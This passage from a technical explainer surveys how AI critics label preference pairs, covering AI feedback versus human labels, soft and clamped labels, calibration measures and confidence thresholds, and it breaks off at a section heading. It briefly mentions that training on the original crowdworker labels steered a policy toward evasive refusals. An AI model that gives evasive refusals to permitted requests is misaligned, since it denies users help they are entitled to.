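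Researchers fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of their prompts. For each of the other prompts, GPT-4 chose between a GPT-3.5 response and one from the fine-tuned model, and they trained the model on these choices with DPO. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of an older model. For most of the models, training on GPT-4's choices raised the win rate substantially, in some cases by more than ten percentage points.

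As a control, the researchers dropped the preference labels and fine-tuned the same open models on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. This worked as well as the full process or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning responses and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude in GPT-4's place gave similar results. The labels helped this little even though the critic also graded the test, which should have favored models trained on its preferences.

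Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and each action has a fixed reward, to explain how imitation could win. There were 100 actions, which can stand for 100 possible answers to one prompt. The teacher's choices centered on the 80th percentile of quality, and the student's on the 40th. In one condition, the student imitated 500,000 of the teacher's choices. In the other, it learned from 500,000 pairs of its own choices, labeled by their true rewards. They fitted a score to these labels and calculated the best resulting policy with the formula DPO starts from, setting $\beta$ to 0.1.

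Because that formula multiplies the student's existing probabilities, an answer the student almost never gives remains rare. Suppose an excellent answer starts out a billion times less likely than a typical one and scores one point higher. The formula multiplies its relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, leaving it roughly 45,000 times less likely than the typical answer. A smaller $\beta$ would raise its relative probability further but also magnify any errors in the learned score. In the simulation, the student improved on its own choices but did worse than the student that imitated the teacher.

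The labels in this simulation had no systematic bias, so better labels would not have solved the problem. The same limit would apply to human labels if the pairs contained no excellent answers. But Sharma and colleagues caution against concluding that developers should replace human comparisons with human-written responses. People often find it easier to recognize a detailed, insightful answer than to write one, while a strong language model can write one cheaply.

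In Constitutional AI, the critic is related to the policy and has no such advantage to pass on, so the improvement most likely comes from the critic recognizing good responses that the policy already gives some of the time. This is plausible for refusing harmful requests, since the 2022 assistant could write a decent refusal when prompted to revise its answer. It is less plausible for facts that both models get wrong, since the correct answer may rarely appear in the response pairs.

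### Equal budgets and mixed labels

Lee and colleagues gave each method the same number of labels, whereas Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, gave each the same budget. They estimated that a human-labeled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness example about one cent. At those prices, $400 buys 307 human examples or about 39,000 synthetic ones. The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used another language model to compare the models' responses with reference responses.

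Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then leveled off. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the researchers raised spending to $1,000. Human data improved the models little at these budgets. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 examples, the best human dataset overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries.

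These results are useful for budgeting but don't isolate the value of the labels. In the synthetic datasets, a fairly recent model wrote the responses and another model labeled them, whereas the human summary data dates from 2020. Banerjee and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses before using the labels, so some of the advantage may come from better responses to imitate, as in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. A model judge may also favor the style of model-written data. Two of the researchers checked the judge on a small sample of 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

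The human data also varied widely in quality. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Lee and colleagues had also found no meaningful improvement from this dataset, with either human or AI labels, after correcting for length. Reddit votes reflect humor and visibility as well as helpfulness, so a human label doesn't necessarily measure what the developer wants.

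Simple mixtures of human and synthetic data have given disappointing results. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for the best purely human result and 72% for the best purely synthetic one. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones for summarization.

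Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, argue that mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labeled dataset does not generally correct the critic's bias. They use the human labels to estimate that bias and subtract it. The critic labels a large set of $N$ pairs, and it also labels a smaller set of $n$ pairs that people have judged. The training loss becomes

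$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, $\hat z$ is the critic's label and $z$ is the person's. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for any difference between the responses in the two sets. Suppose the policy gives the critic's choice a probability of 80%, but a person preferred the other response. The loss is about 0.22 under the critic's label and 1.61 under the person's. The bracket is therefore −1.39, and subtracting it raises the loss for favoring the critic's choice. If the person and the critic agree, the bracket is zero, so the correction comes entirely from their disagreements.

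In experiments on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, this method did better than simple mixing and came close to training on all the available clean labels, although the experiments used labels from a model where human labels weren't available. The method assumes the human labels are right. If Bai and colleagues had applied it with their original crowdworker labels, it would have steered the policy back toward evasive refusals.

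Another option is to choose which pairs people should label. For *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected both human and model labels for 10,000 pairs. They trained a model to predict how well a preference model would perform under any split of the pairs between human and model labels, then chose the split with the best predicted performance. They report that the resulting preference models beat those trained on either source alone, and that the approach also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Human labels were particularly useful for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex intent. The contrast with the failed mixtures suggests that the choice of pairs for people to label matters a great deal.

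### What developers use now

Published work suggests that developers still pay for human preference labels. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that, on two standard tests, preference models trained on its new human-labeled data were more than 5% more accurate than models trained on the best earlier dataset it compared. The earlier datasets also included human labels, so this result is better evidence for labeling carefully than for choosing human labels over synthetic ones.

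*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and model labeling at a much larger scale. People verify labels under a strict protocol, and model judges guided by those human preferences extend the verification to millions of pairs. The process repeatedly searches for pairs on which the current preference model does poorly. It reduced a pool of 40 million pairs to 26 million for training.

The largest laboratories disclose less, and the sources cited here don't show which pairs they still send to people. Lambert writes that these laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that synthetic data performs comparably. He names NVIDIA as one company that uses both kinds of data, and advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expect to add human feedback as they grow. According to *RLAIF vs RLHF*, a blog post from the vendor OpenTrain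 AI, Anthropic's documentation for its older Claude 4 models describes a combination of human feedback and Constitutional AI.

### Conditions that favor each source

Synthetic labels are most attractive when a developer can write down the principle. For example, a developer can ask for refusals without lectures in one sentence, and a capable critic can apply that principle to every pair. People have an advantage when they can recognize a quality that nobody has described, such as a tone that suits a particular product. Lambert mentions finer control of this kind as a possible reason companies keep buying human labels, but notes that researchers haven't studied it.

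Which labels to replace also depends on their purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgment, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority over the outcome. Written principles can replace many labels that only extend the designers' judgment. But if a developer consults people because they should have a say in how a model behaves, replacing them with a critic takes away that say, even if the critic predicts their views accurately.

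The critic must also be able to detect the fault. Trying it on a sample of pairs with known faults can help test this, and the results may differ sharply between tasks, as they did in *HRLAIF*. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that preference models trained on human labels generalize poorly to unfamiliar inputs. Strong models that reason before judging do better on these inputs but require more compute. A developer whose prompts are changing quickly may therefore prefer a strong critic to an old set of human labels.

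Finally, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the critic. In mathematics and programming, a known answer or a test can often serve as that measure and also label the pairs. For open-ended advice, the measure may have to be a person's judgment of the trained policy. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained experts as the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment. Expertise matters there because an ordinary crowdworker may believe the same medical misconception as the policy and the critic. Replacing that worker's label with the critic's would save money without correcting the error.

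## Recording how sure the critic is

A person labeling a preference pair usually just picks the better response. A critic also gives each option a probability. Developers can keep this probability as a soft label, round it to a hard label, which treats the verdict as certain, or clamp it to keep it within a set limit. The choice affects how far a mistaken verdict can move the preference model.

### From a verdict to a score gap

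Before a language model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write. In terms of the logits for "A" and "B", written $l_A$ and $l_B$, the soft label is

$$q = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}} = \sigma(l_A - l_B).$$

In the wifi example, this calculation turned probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18 into a label of 0.7 and discarded the other 0.40, which the model had spread over other continuations. Probabilities of 0.0042 and 0.0018 would also give 0.7, even though a model that almost never answers with either letter has probably misunderstood the question.

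Let $\Delta$ be the preference model's score for response A minus its score for response B. The loss for a soft label weighs both possible outcomes:

$$\ell = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

If $q$ is 1, the second term vanishes and leaves the usual loss for a hard label. The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$. Training therefore widens the gap while the preference model's own probability for A is below the label, and narrows it when that probability is above the label. The two match when

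$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

| Label for A | Score gap | Growth in the policy's odds of A over B, if $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.5 times |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 58 times |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | about a million times |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | about $10^{20}$ times |
| 1 (hard label) | no limit | no limit |

The last column uses the formula for the optimal policy, which is the starting point for deriving DPO. Real policies shift less than this because training stops long before they reach that optimum and the preference model has to fit many pairs at once. Still, the difference between labels of 0.6 and 0.99 is much larger than it looks.

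For a soft label, the target gap is exactly $l_A - l_B$. The preference model therefore learns the critic's logit gap, including any overconfidence in it.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels in 2022

When the critic answered without reasoning first, Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the critic's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. If a calibrated critic gives response A a probability of 0.7 in each of 100 similar pairs, its preference for A will be wrong in about 30 of them. Soft labels train the preference model to score A about 0.85 higher than the other response, a modest gap that suits the group as a whole. Rounding the labels makes all 100 verdicts for A certain, which removes the information that about 30 are likely to be wrong.

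Later work on judging gives some support for keeping the probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking a judge's single most likely answer with averaging over all its possible answers, weighted by probability. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The comparison measured the judges' accuracy but did not test policies trained on their labels.

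Written reasoning makes the probabilities much less informative. Because the reasoning usually names a winner, the probability of "A" ends up close to 0 or 1 even if the critic could easily have reasoned its way to the other answer. If $c$ stands for one piece of reasoning, the probability a developer would want is an average over all the reasoning the critic might have written:

$$P(\text{A}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{A} \mid c).$$

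A single sample gives $P(\text{A} \mid c)$ for only one piece of reasoning $c$, so estimating the average takes several samples per pair. Five samples for each of the 182,831 harmlessness labels would have required about 914,000 pieces of reasoning.

Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities instead. Limiting them to 20–80% improved results slightly, and 40–60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers call these improvements qualitative and give no measurements, so the experiment is weak evidence for any particular limit.

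Clamping reduces the damage from a confident mistake. If the critic gives the worse response a probability of 0.99, the preference model learns a score gap of 4.6 in the wrong direction. Clamping that probability to 0.6 reduces the gap to 0.4. But a probability of 0.61 also becomes 0.6, which erases the difference between a confident verdict and a barely confident one. Because written reasoning had pushed most probabilities to the extremes, most of the clamped labels were probably either 0.4 or 0.6, so they carried little more information than hard labels. Clamping may also have reduced the influence of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, since the human helpfulness labels in the same dataset were hard labels.

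The original method did not drop pairs when the critic's confidence was low. A label of 0.51 trained the model to score the two responses only 0.04 apart, so soft labels already gave doubtful pairs very little influence.

### Measuring calibration

A critic is well calibrated if, for example, its verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

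$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_i - \text{confidence}_i\big|.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of verdicts in bin $i$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a critic judges 100 pairs:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

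The ECE is 10.5 percentage points, or 0.105. The critic is reliable about its doubts but overconfident when it claims to be nearly sure.

A critic can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts to trust. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that a judge that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero. The critic in the table is right 73% of the time, so it could achieve this by reporting 73% for every verdict. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

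Even a well-calibrated critic can have a consistent misconception. If it gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the same whether the ten mistakes are scattered at random or all concern one subject on which the policy is wrong in the same way. ECE also depends on the labels that researchers treat as correct, so it doesn't detect mistakes in those labels.

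### How well calibrated judges are

Bai and colleagues checked the 2022 labels on comparisons they had written themselves and found the critic, a pretrained model, reasonably well calibrated. Recent tests have mostly used models trained further as assistants, and the results are less encouraging.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a judge's probabilities with reference labels on 490 pairs. Most of the judge's token probabilities for response A were above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the highest bin they averaged 0.98, but A was better only 61% of the time. Training on 0.98 as a soft label would produce a gap of 3.9, nearly nine times the 0.45 that a 61% success rate justifies. Clamping at 60% would have brought the gap very close to 0.45. This may help explain why such a severe limit worked for Bai and colleagues, although their critic and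 data were different.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. When the judges stated their confidence as a number, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from about 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for the much smaller Mistral-Nemo, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 18 and GPT-4o at 39. These pairs are deliberately difficult, so calibration may be better on ordinary ones. Several judges also scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers don't explain why. The largest calibration errors may therefore partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers.

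Higher confidence does not always mean better judgment, either. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-4's verdicts by confidence and found that agreement with people did not rise steadily with confidence. This was true both when they measured confidence by token probabilities and when they used a more elaborate measure, which prompts the judge with examples from several simulated annotators and combines the results. If confidence ranks the verdicts in the wrong order, a soft label can give a bad verdict more influence than a good one.

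### Other ways to measure confidence

There are other ways to measure the critic's confidence besides token probabilities from a single comparison. Each detects a particular kind of unreliability, but all of them can miss a consistent misconception. Suppose a user asks when to report a missing relative. Response A recommends waiting 24 hours, which is a common misconception, and Response B correctly recommends calling the police right away. The critic has learned the misconception from its training text and prefers A.

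#### Repeated reasoning

A developer can sample the critic's reasoning several times and average the resulting probabilities, or count how many samples favor each response. If four samples end with a probability of 0.99 for A and one ends with 0.02, the average is about 0.8. Repeated sampling detects verdicts that depend on which line of reasoning the critic follows.

Sampling a judge repeatedly doesn't reliably improve its calibration. Tian and colleagues sampled each judge ten times and used the share of votes for the winning response as its confidence. For 9 of the 14 judges, this gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence did. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE rose from 18 to 34.5 points. It was right on 64% of pairs, so its ECE would have been 35.7 if all ten votes had agreed every time. The two figures are close, so its votes were probably unanimous on nearly every pair,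 including the ones it got wrong. Unanimous votes also produce a label of exactly 1, which is the same as a hard label. Sampling did help some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose ECE fell from 12 to 7.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this kind of unanimity in question answering. They defined a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across the model's default answer and all 15 random samples. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is roughly chance or worse.

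These models were answering questions rather than judging pairs, but a critic that consistently holds a false belief would have the same problem. In the missing-person example, every sample might say that police must wait a day before they can act, and then choose A. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes an AI judge's score as $R^*(x) + \delta(x)$, the true quality plus a bias. Averaging more samples removes noise but leaves this bias in place.

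#### Order swapping

Lee and colleagues reduced position bias by querying their critic in both orders and averaging the results. For response A, the average is

$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\text{A first}} + p_{\text{A second}}\big).$$

If response A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The averaged label is closer to 0.5 because much of the critic's original confidence came from the order of the responses.

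*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on three datasets of human preferences. On MT-Bench, averaging reduced ECE from 0.19–0.24 with one order to 0.14–0.17. For the smallest model on RewardBench, it reduced ECE from 0.21 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 76% to 81%. Averaging the probabilities also worked better than checking whether the two verdicts agreed, because that check treats a verdict at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99.

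The method is an improvement that needs only two queries per pair, but it can detect only errors that depend on position. The critic in the missing-person example might give response A 0.97 in one order and 0.95 in the other, and the average of 0.96 would still look like a confident verdict.

#### Stated confidence

A developer can also prompt the critic to state its confidence as a number. This detects uncertainty that the critic can report but that doesn't appear in the probability of a single answer letter. Results vary widely between studies.

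Landesberg asked the judge directly for the probability that A was better than B. When its answers averaged 0.88, A was better 76% of the time, a much smaller error than for token probabilities. The average error, with each bin weighted equally, was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The judge's answers were less reliable in the middle of the scale. When they averaged 0.69, A was better only 46% of the time.

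Badshah and colleagues found that stated confidence often had a low ECE but an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, so it did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. On one dataset, their 70-billion-parameter judge had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.47. A judge could get such results by stating a confidence roughly equal to its average accuracy almost every time. The conflict with Landesberg's findings may come from the models or from the wording of the question, because asking for the probability that A is better differs from asking how sure the judge is of its choice.

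Either way, the recorded confidence can reflect only the critic's own uncertainty. If the critic treats the 24-hour rule as fact, it will probably report high confidence in response A.

#### Agreement between successive versions

In self-rewarding training, one model acts as both policy and critic over several rounds. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, used agreement between successive versions of such a model to set the soft label. For each prompt, the current model writes five responses. The current version and the previous one each rank them, using the implied scores from DPO. The responses form ten pairs, and the researchers compare the rankings with Kendall's tau:

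$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

If the versions agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. Wang and colleagues average $C$ over all prompts and use the result as the label for every pair in that round, with the current model's top-ranked response as the winner and its bottom-ranked response as the loser. The loss is

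$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-C)\,\ell_{\text{reversed}},$$

where the second term is the DPO loss with winner and loser swapped. This detects unstable rankings, which are common when responses are similar in quality. But because every pair gets the same label, the method, like tight clamping, doesn't distinguish a clear case from a close one.

After two rounds with Llama 3, CREAM averaged 83.4% on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 80.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. With the weaker Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding fell to 40.1%, while CREAM reached 50.5%. A version with a fixed soft label, chosen by trial and error, reached 81.3% with Llama 3 and 50.0% with Llama 2. So for Llama 2, nearly all of the benefit came from using softer labels rather than from measuring agreement.

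Agreement also overstated accuracy. By the later comparison, CREAM's successive versions of Llama 3 had an average $C$ of 0.92, compared with 0.46 for ordinary self-rewarding, but its accuracy at choosing the better response was at most 70%. Training on a label of 0.92 pushes the gap toward 2.4, while 70% accuracy would justify a gap of only about 0.85. Successive versions share nearly all their training, so both could easily rank the 24-hour advice first. If the first round of training reinforces the misconception, the next version may agree even more strongly.

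### Correcting the confidence

If a developer has some trustworthy labels, they can adjust the critic's probabilities to match its measured accuracy. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$q' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + b\right).$$

For preference pairs with order swapping, $b$ should be close to zero because neither response has a special position. An $a$ below 1 then shrinks every score gap by the same proportion. With $a = 0.3$, 0.99 becomes 0.80 and 0.6 becomes 0.53. Like clamping, this limits confident mistakes, but it preserves the difference between sure and unsure verdicts.

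Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the method to a related task, in which a judge estimates whether a single answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They averaged over option orders and fitted the two numbers on 1,024 labeled answers from other models. On 25,600 answers from the policy they were training, the judge's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.141. A judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with an output layer trained to give probabilities for decisions, had an ECE of 0.074. The token probabilities were too low on average, so judges are not always overconfident.

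The correction did not transfer well for token probabilities. When the researchers applied the mathematics fit to four other subjects, ECE rose in all of them, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. The version with the trained output layer improved in all four, but on programming tasks, answers that it had originally scored above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it can't detect some of the cases in which the code fails.

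Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy either. The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge solved 76.8% of the test problems and the other policy solved 75.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. This may be because more than half of the groups of answers used in training contained only correct or only incorrect answers, so distinguishing between answers within them could teach the policy little.

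For the missing-person question, rescaling with $a = 0.3$ again could turn a label of 0.97 for the 24-hour advice into 0.74. The preference model would learn a smaller gap but would still favor waiting. As long as $a$ is positive and $b$ is zero, rescaling cannot move a label from one side of 0.5 to the other.

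## Setting a confidence threshold

A developer who has recorded the critic's confidence can use it to decide how far to trust each label. Developers usually set a confidence threshold and train on the pairs above it unchanged. The developer then drops the remaining pairs, gives them less weight, or sends them to human reviewers.

Choosing a threshold takes some trusted labels, usually from people, for a random sample of the pairs the critic has judged. For each candidate threshold, the developer measures coverage, which is the share of pairs that survive, and accuracy, which is the share of surviving labels that match the trusted ones. The 100 verdicts in the earlier calibration example give these results:

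| Threshold | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73 | 100% | 73% |
| 80% | 80 | 61 | 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 50% | 80% |

Dropping half the pairs raises accuracy by seven percentage points. Without trusted labels to check against, a developer might have expected a 95% threshold to give 95% accuracy. Accuracy and the number of pairs kept both matter, because a very strict threshold can give excellent accuracy but leave too few pairs to train on.

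Some developers use the gap between two scores as a measure of confidence. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt, having another model score them from 1 to 10, and pairing the highest with the lowest. The developers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy wouldn't simply learn to prefer a certain length. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) pairs the best and worst of eight candidates and keeps the pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.2. The same gap could be large for one scoring model and trivial for another, so developers need trusted labels to interpret it too.

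A stricter threshold doesn't always change much. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) compares minimum gaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which left 983, 828 and 341 pairs. All three trained models beat the original and differed only marginally from each other. However, the evaluation used the same judging procedure that produced the training pairs, so any mistakes the judge made consistently could have gone undetected.

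### The best and worst of 64 responses

Much of this practice follows *West-of-N* (2024), in which Pace, Mallinson and colleagues used one preference model to make training data for another. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". By then, researchers had long trained models on the models' own most confident labels, and other groups were making best-and-worst pairs for DPO at about the same time.

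The method starts with a base preference model trained on human labels. For each new prompt, the policy generates 64 responses and the base model compares them in an elimination tournament. It then compares winners with winners and losers with losers until one of each remains. The overall winner and loser become a synthetic pair, and a new preference model is trained on equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs.

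The researchers then tested two filters. The first ranks the synthetic pairs by the base model's confidence and keeps only those above a chosen quantile, such as the top half. The second does the same with the probability that the policy would write the two responses. This removes unusual responses that the preference model would rarely need to score. The researchers chose both cutoffs by performance on validation data. Filtering by confidence raised accuracy on human labels more than filtering by likelihood did, and filtering by likelihood helped the new preference model pick better responses from the policy.

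Selecting extreme pairs mattered even without these filters. On summaries, Pace and colleagues compared several ways of adding synthetic pairs:

| Training data for the preference model | Accuracy on unseen human labels | Win rate of its favorite among 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus synthetic labels on two ordinary responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
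| Plus best response against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rates are against a single ordinary response, as judged by a separate preference model trained on other human labels. When the base model labeled whichever two responses the policy wrote, its mistakes made the new preference model slightly worse. Choosing the best and worst of 64 responses gave the base model much easier comparisons, and the improvement was at least as large as the one from doubling the human data.

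Pace and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the accuracy of these labels. Let $P$ be the base model's probability that one response is better than another, and $P^*$ the true probability. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any pair of responses. With an unlimited number of responses, the selected pair is the one on which the base model is most confident, so for any other pair $a$ and $b$,

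$$P^*(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) \ge P(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) - \varepsilon \ge P(a \succ b) - \varepsilon \ge P^*(a \succ b) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If the policy can write at least one pair in which one response is certainly better, the last term reaches $1 - 2\varepsilon$. A base model that is never off by more than $\varepsilon = 0.05$ therefore labels the selected pairs correctly at least 90% of the time.

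This condition fails in a blind spot. In the missing-person example, the critic might give the 24-hour advice a probability of 0.97 when the true figure is 0.02. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.95 and the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

Selecting only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses can even make a shared error worse. Suppose 63 of the 64 responses recommend waiting 24 hours and one recommends calling the police right away. A random pair would include the correct response only one time in 32. But a critic with the same error would probably rank the correct response last, so the method would often select it as the rejected response. Pace and colleagues recognized that sampling many responses could exploit flaws in the base model, but they saw no sign of this with up to 64. They measured averages over whole datasets, which could hide a problem confined to a few topics.

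Although filtering synthetic labels by confidence helps, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that filtering human-labeled summaries this way made the preference model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Filtering leaves less data, which matters more when each label is expensive. And a person's judgment on a close call may still be useful, because people are a better guide to human preferences than the base model is. Their paper doesn't test either explanation directly, but both are plausible, and the second suggests that the same threshold shouldn't apply to both human and synthetic labels.

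### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that works on a sample may do worse on new pairs, partly because the sample's results depend on chance. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a target rate of agreement with people. The developer sets the target, such as 90%, and accepts a small risk $\delta$, such as 10%, that an unrepresentative sample will lead to a threshold that misses the target.

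In the main experiments, 500 pairs with human labels served as the sample. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts the verdicts above the threshold, $n$, and the ones among them that disagree with people, $k$. It then finds the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few disagreements:

$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\big\{R : P\big(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k\big) \ge \delta\big\}.$$

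Here $\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent verdicts if each has probability $R$ of being wrong. The procedure stops when this upper limit exceeds the permitted error rate and uses the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 10%. At one threshold, the judge accepts 100 pairs, and its labels differ from human labels on 5. The upper limit on the error rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge accepts 200 pairs, and its labels differ on 18. The observed rate of 9% is below the permitted rate, but the upper limit is about 12%, so the developer keeps the stricter threshold.

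The full method uses several judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no label. Jung and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones over 1,000 random splits of the data. They counted a split as a success if the accepted verdicts reached the target agreement.

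| How the threshold was chosen | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Success | Chat, 85% target: coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept GPT-4's verdicts if its confidence reaches the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Accept GPT-4's verdicts above the lowest threshold that meets the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Use the upper limit, with three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

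The second method had about the same coverage as the third but met the target only about half the time. The upper limit therefore made the result much more dependable with little loss of coverage. On the chat data, the two cheaper judges handled more than 80% of the accepted pairs.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The sample must come from the same distribution as the pairs the judge will label. Jung and colleagues relaxed this condition by setting the threshold on responses from one group of models and testing it on responses from another. The method still succeeded more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for a developer who changes policies, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of prompts, because all the prompts came from the same chat dataset.

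The procedure also assumes that errors generally become more common as the threshold falls, which is why it can start with the strictest threshold and stop at the first failure. Finally, it treats the majority of human annotators as correct. Where annotators disagree, merging their labels can make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that such merged labels often make language models appear to match or beat people at judging code summaries and descriptions of code changes.

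Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted pairs. A judge could meet a 90% target overall and be wrong about nearly every pair on one topic.

Badshah and colleagues, like Jung and colleagues, limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) instead limits the average loss over all pairs, with a loss of one for a wrong verdict and zero for a pair that the judge leaves to people. If the judge accepts half the pairs, a 10% limit on that average would allow 20% of the accepted labels to be wrong. Only the accepted labels go straight into training, so a developer building a dataset should usually limit the error rate among those labels directly. Both methods need the sample and the new pairs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical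 difference. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this work to judges that choose among more than two responses.

#### Learning the order of confidence

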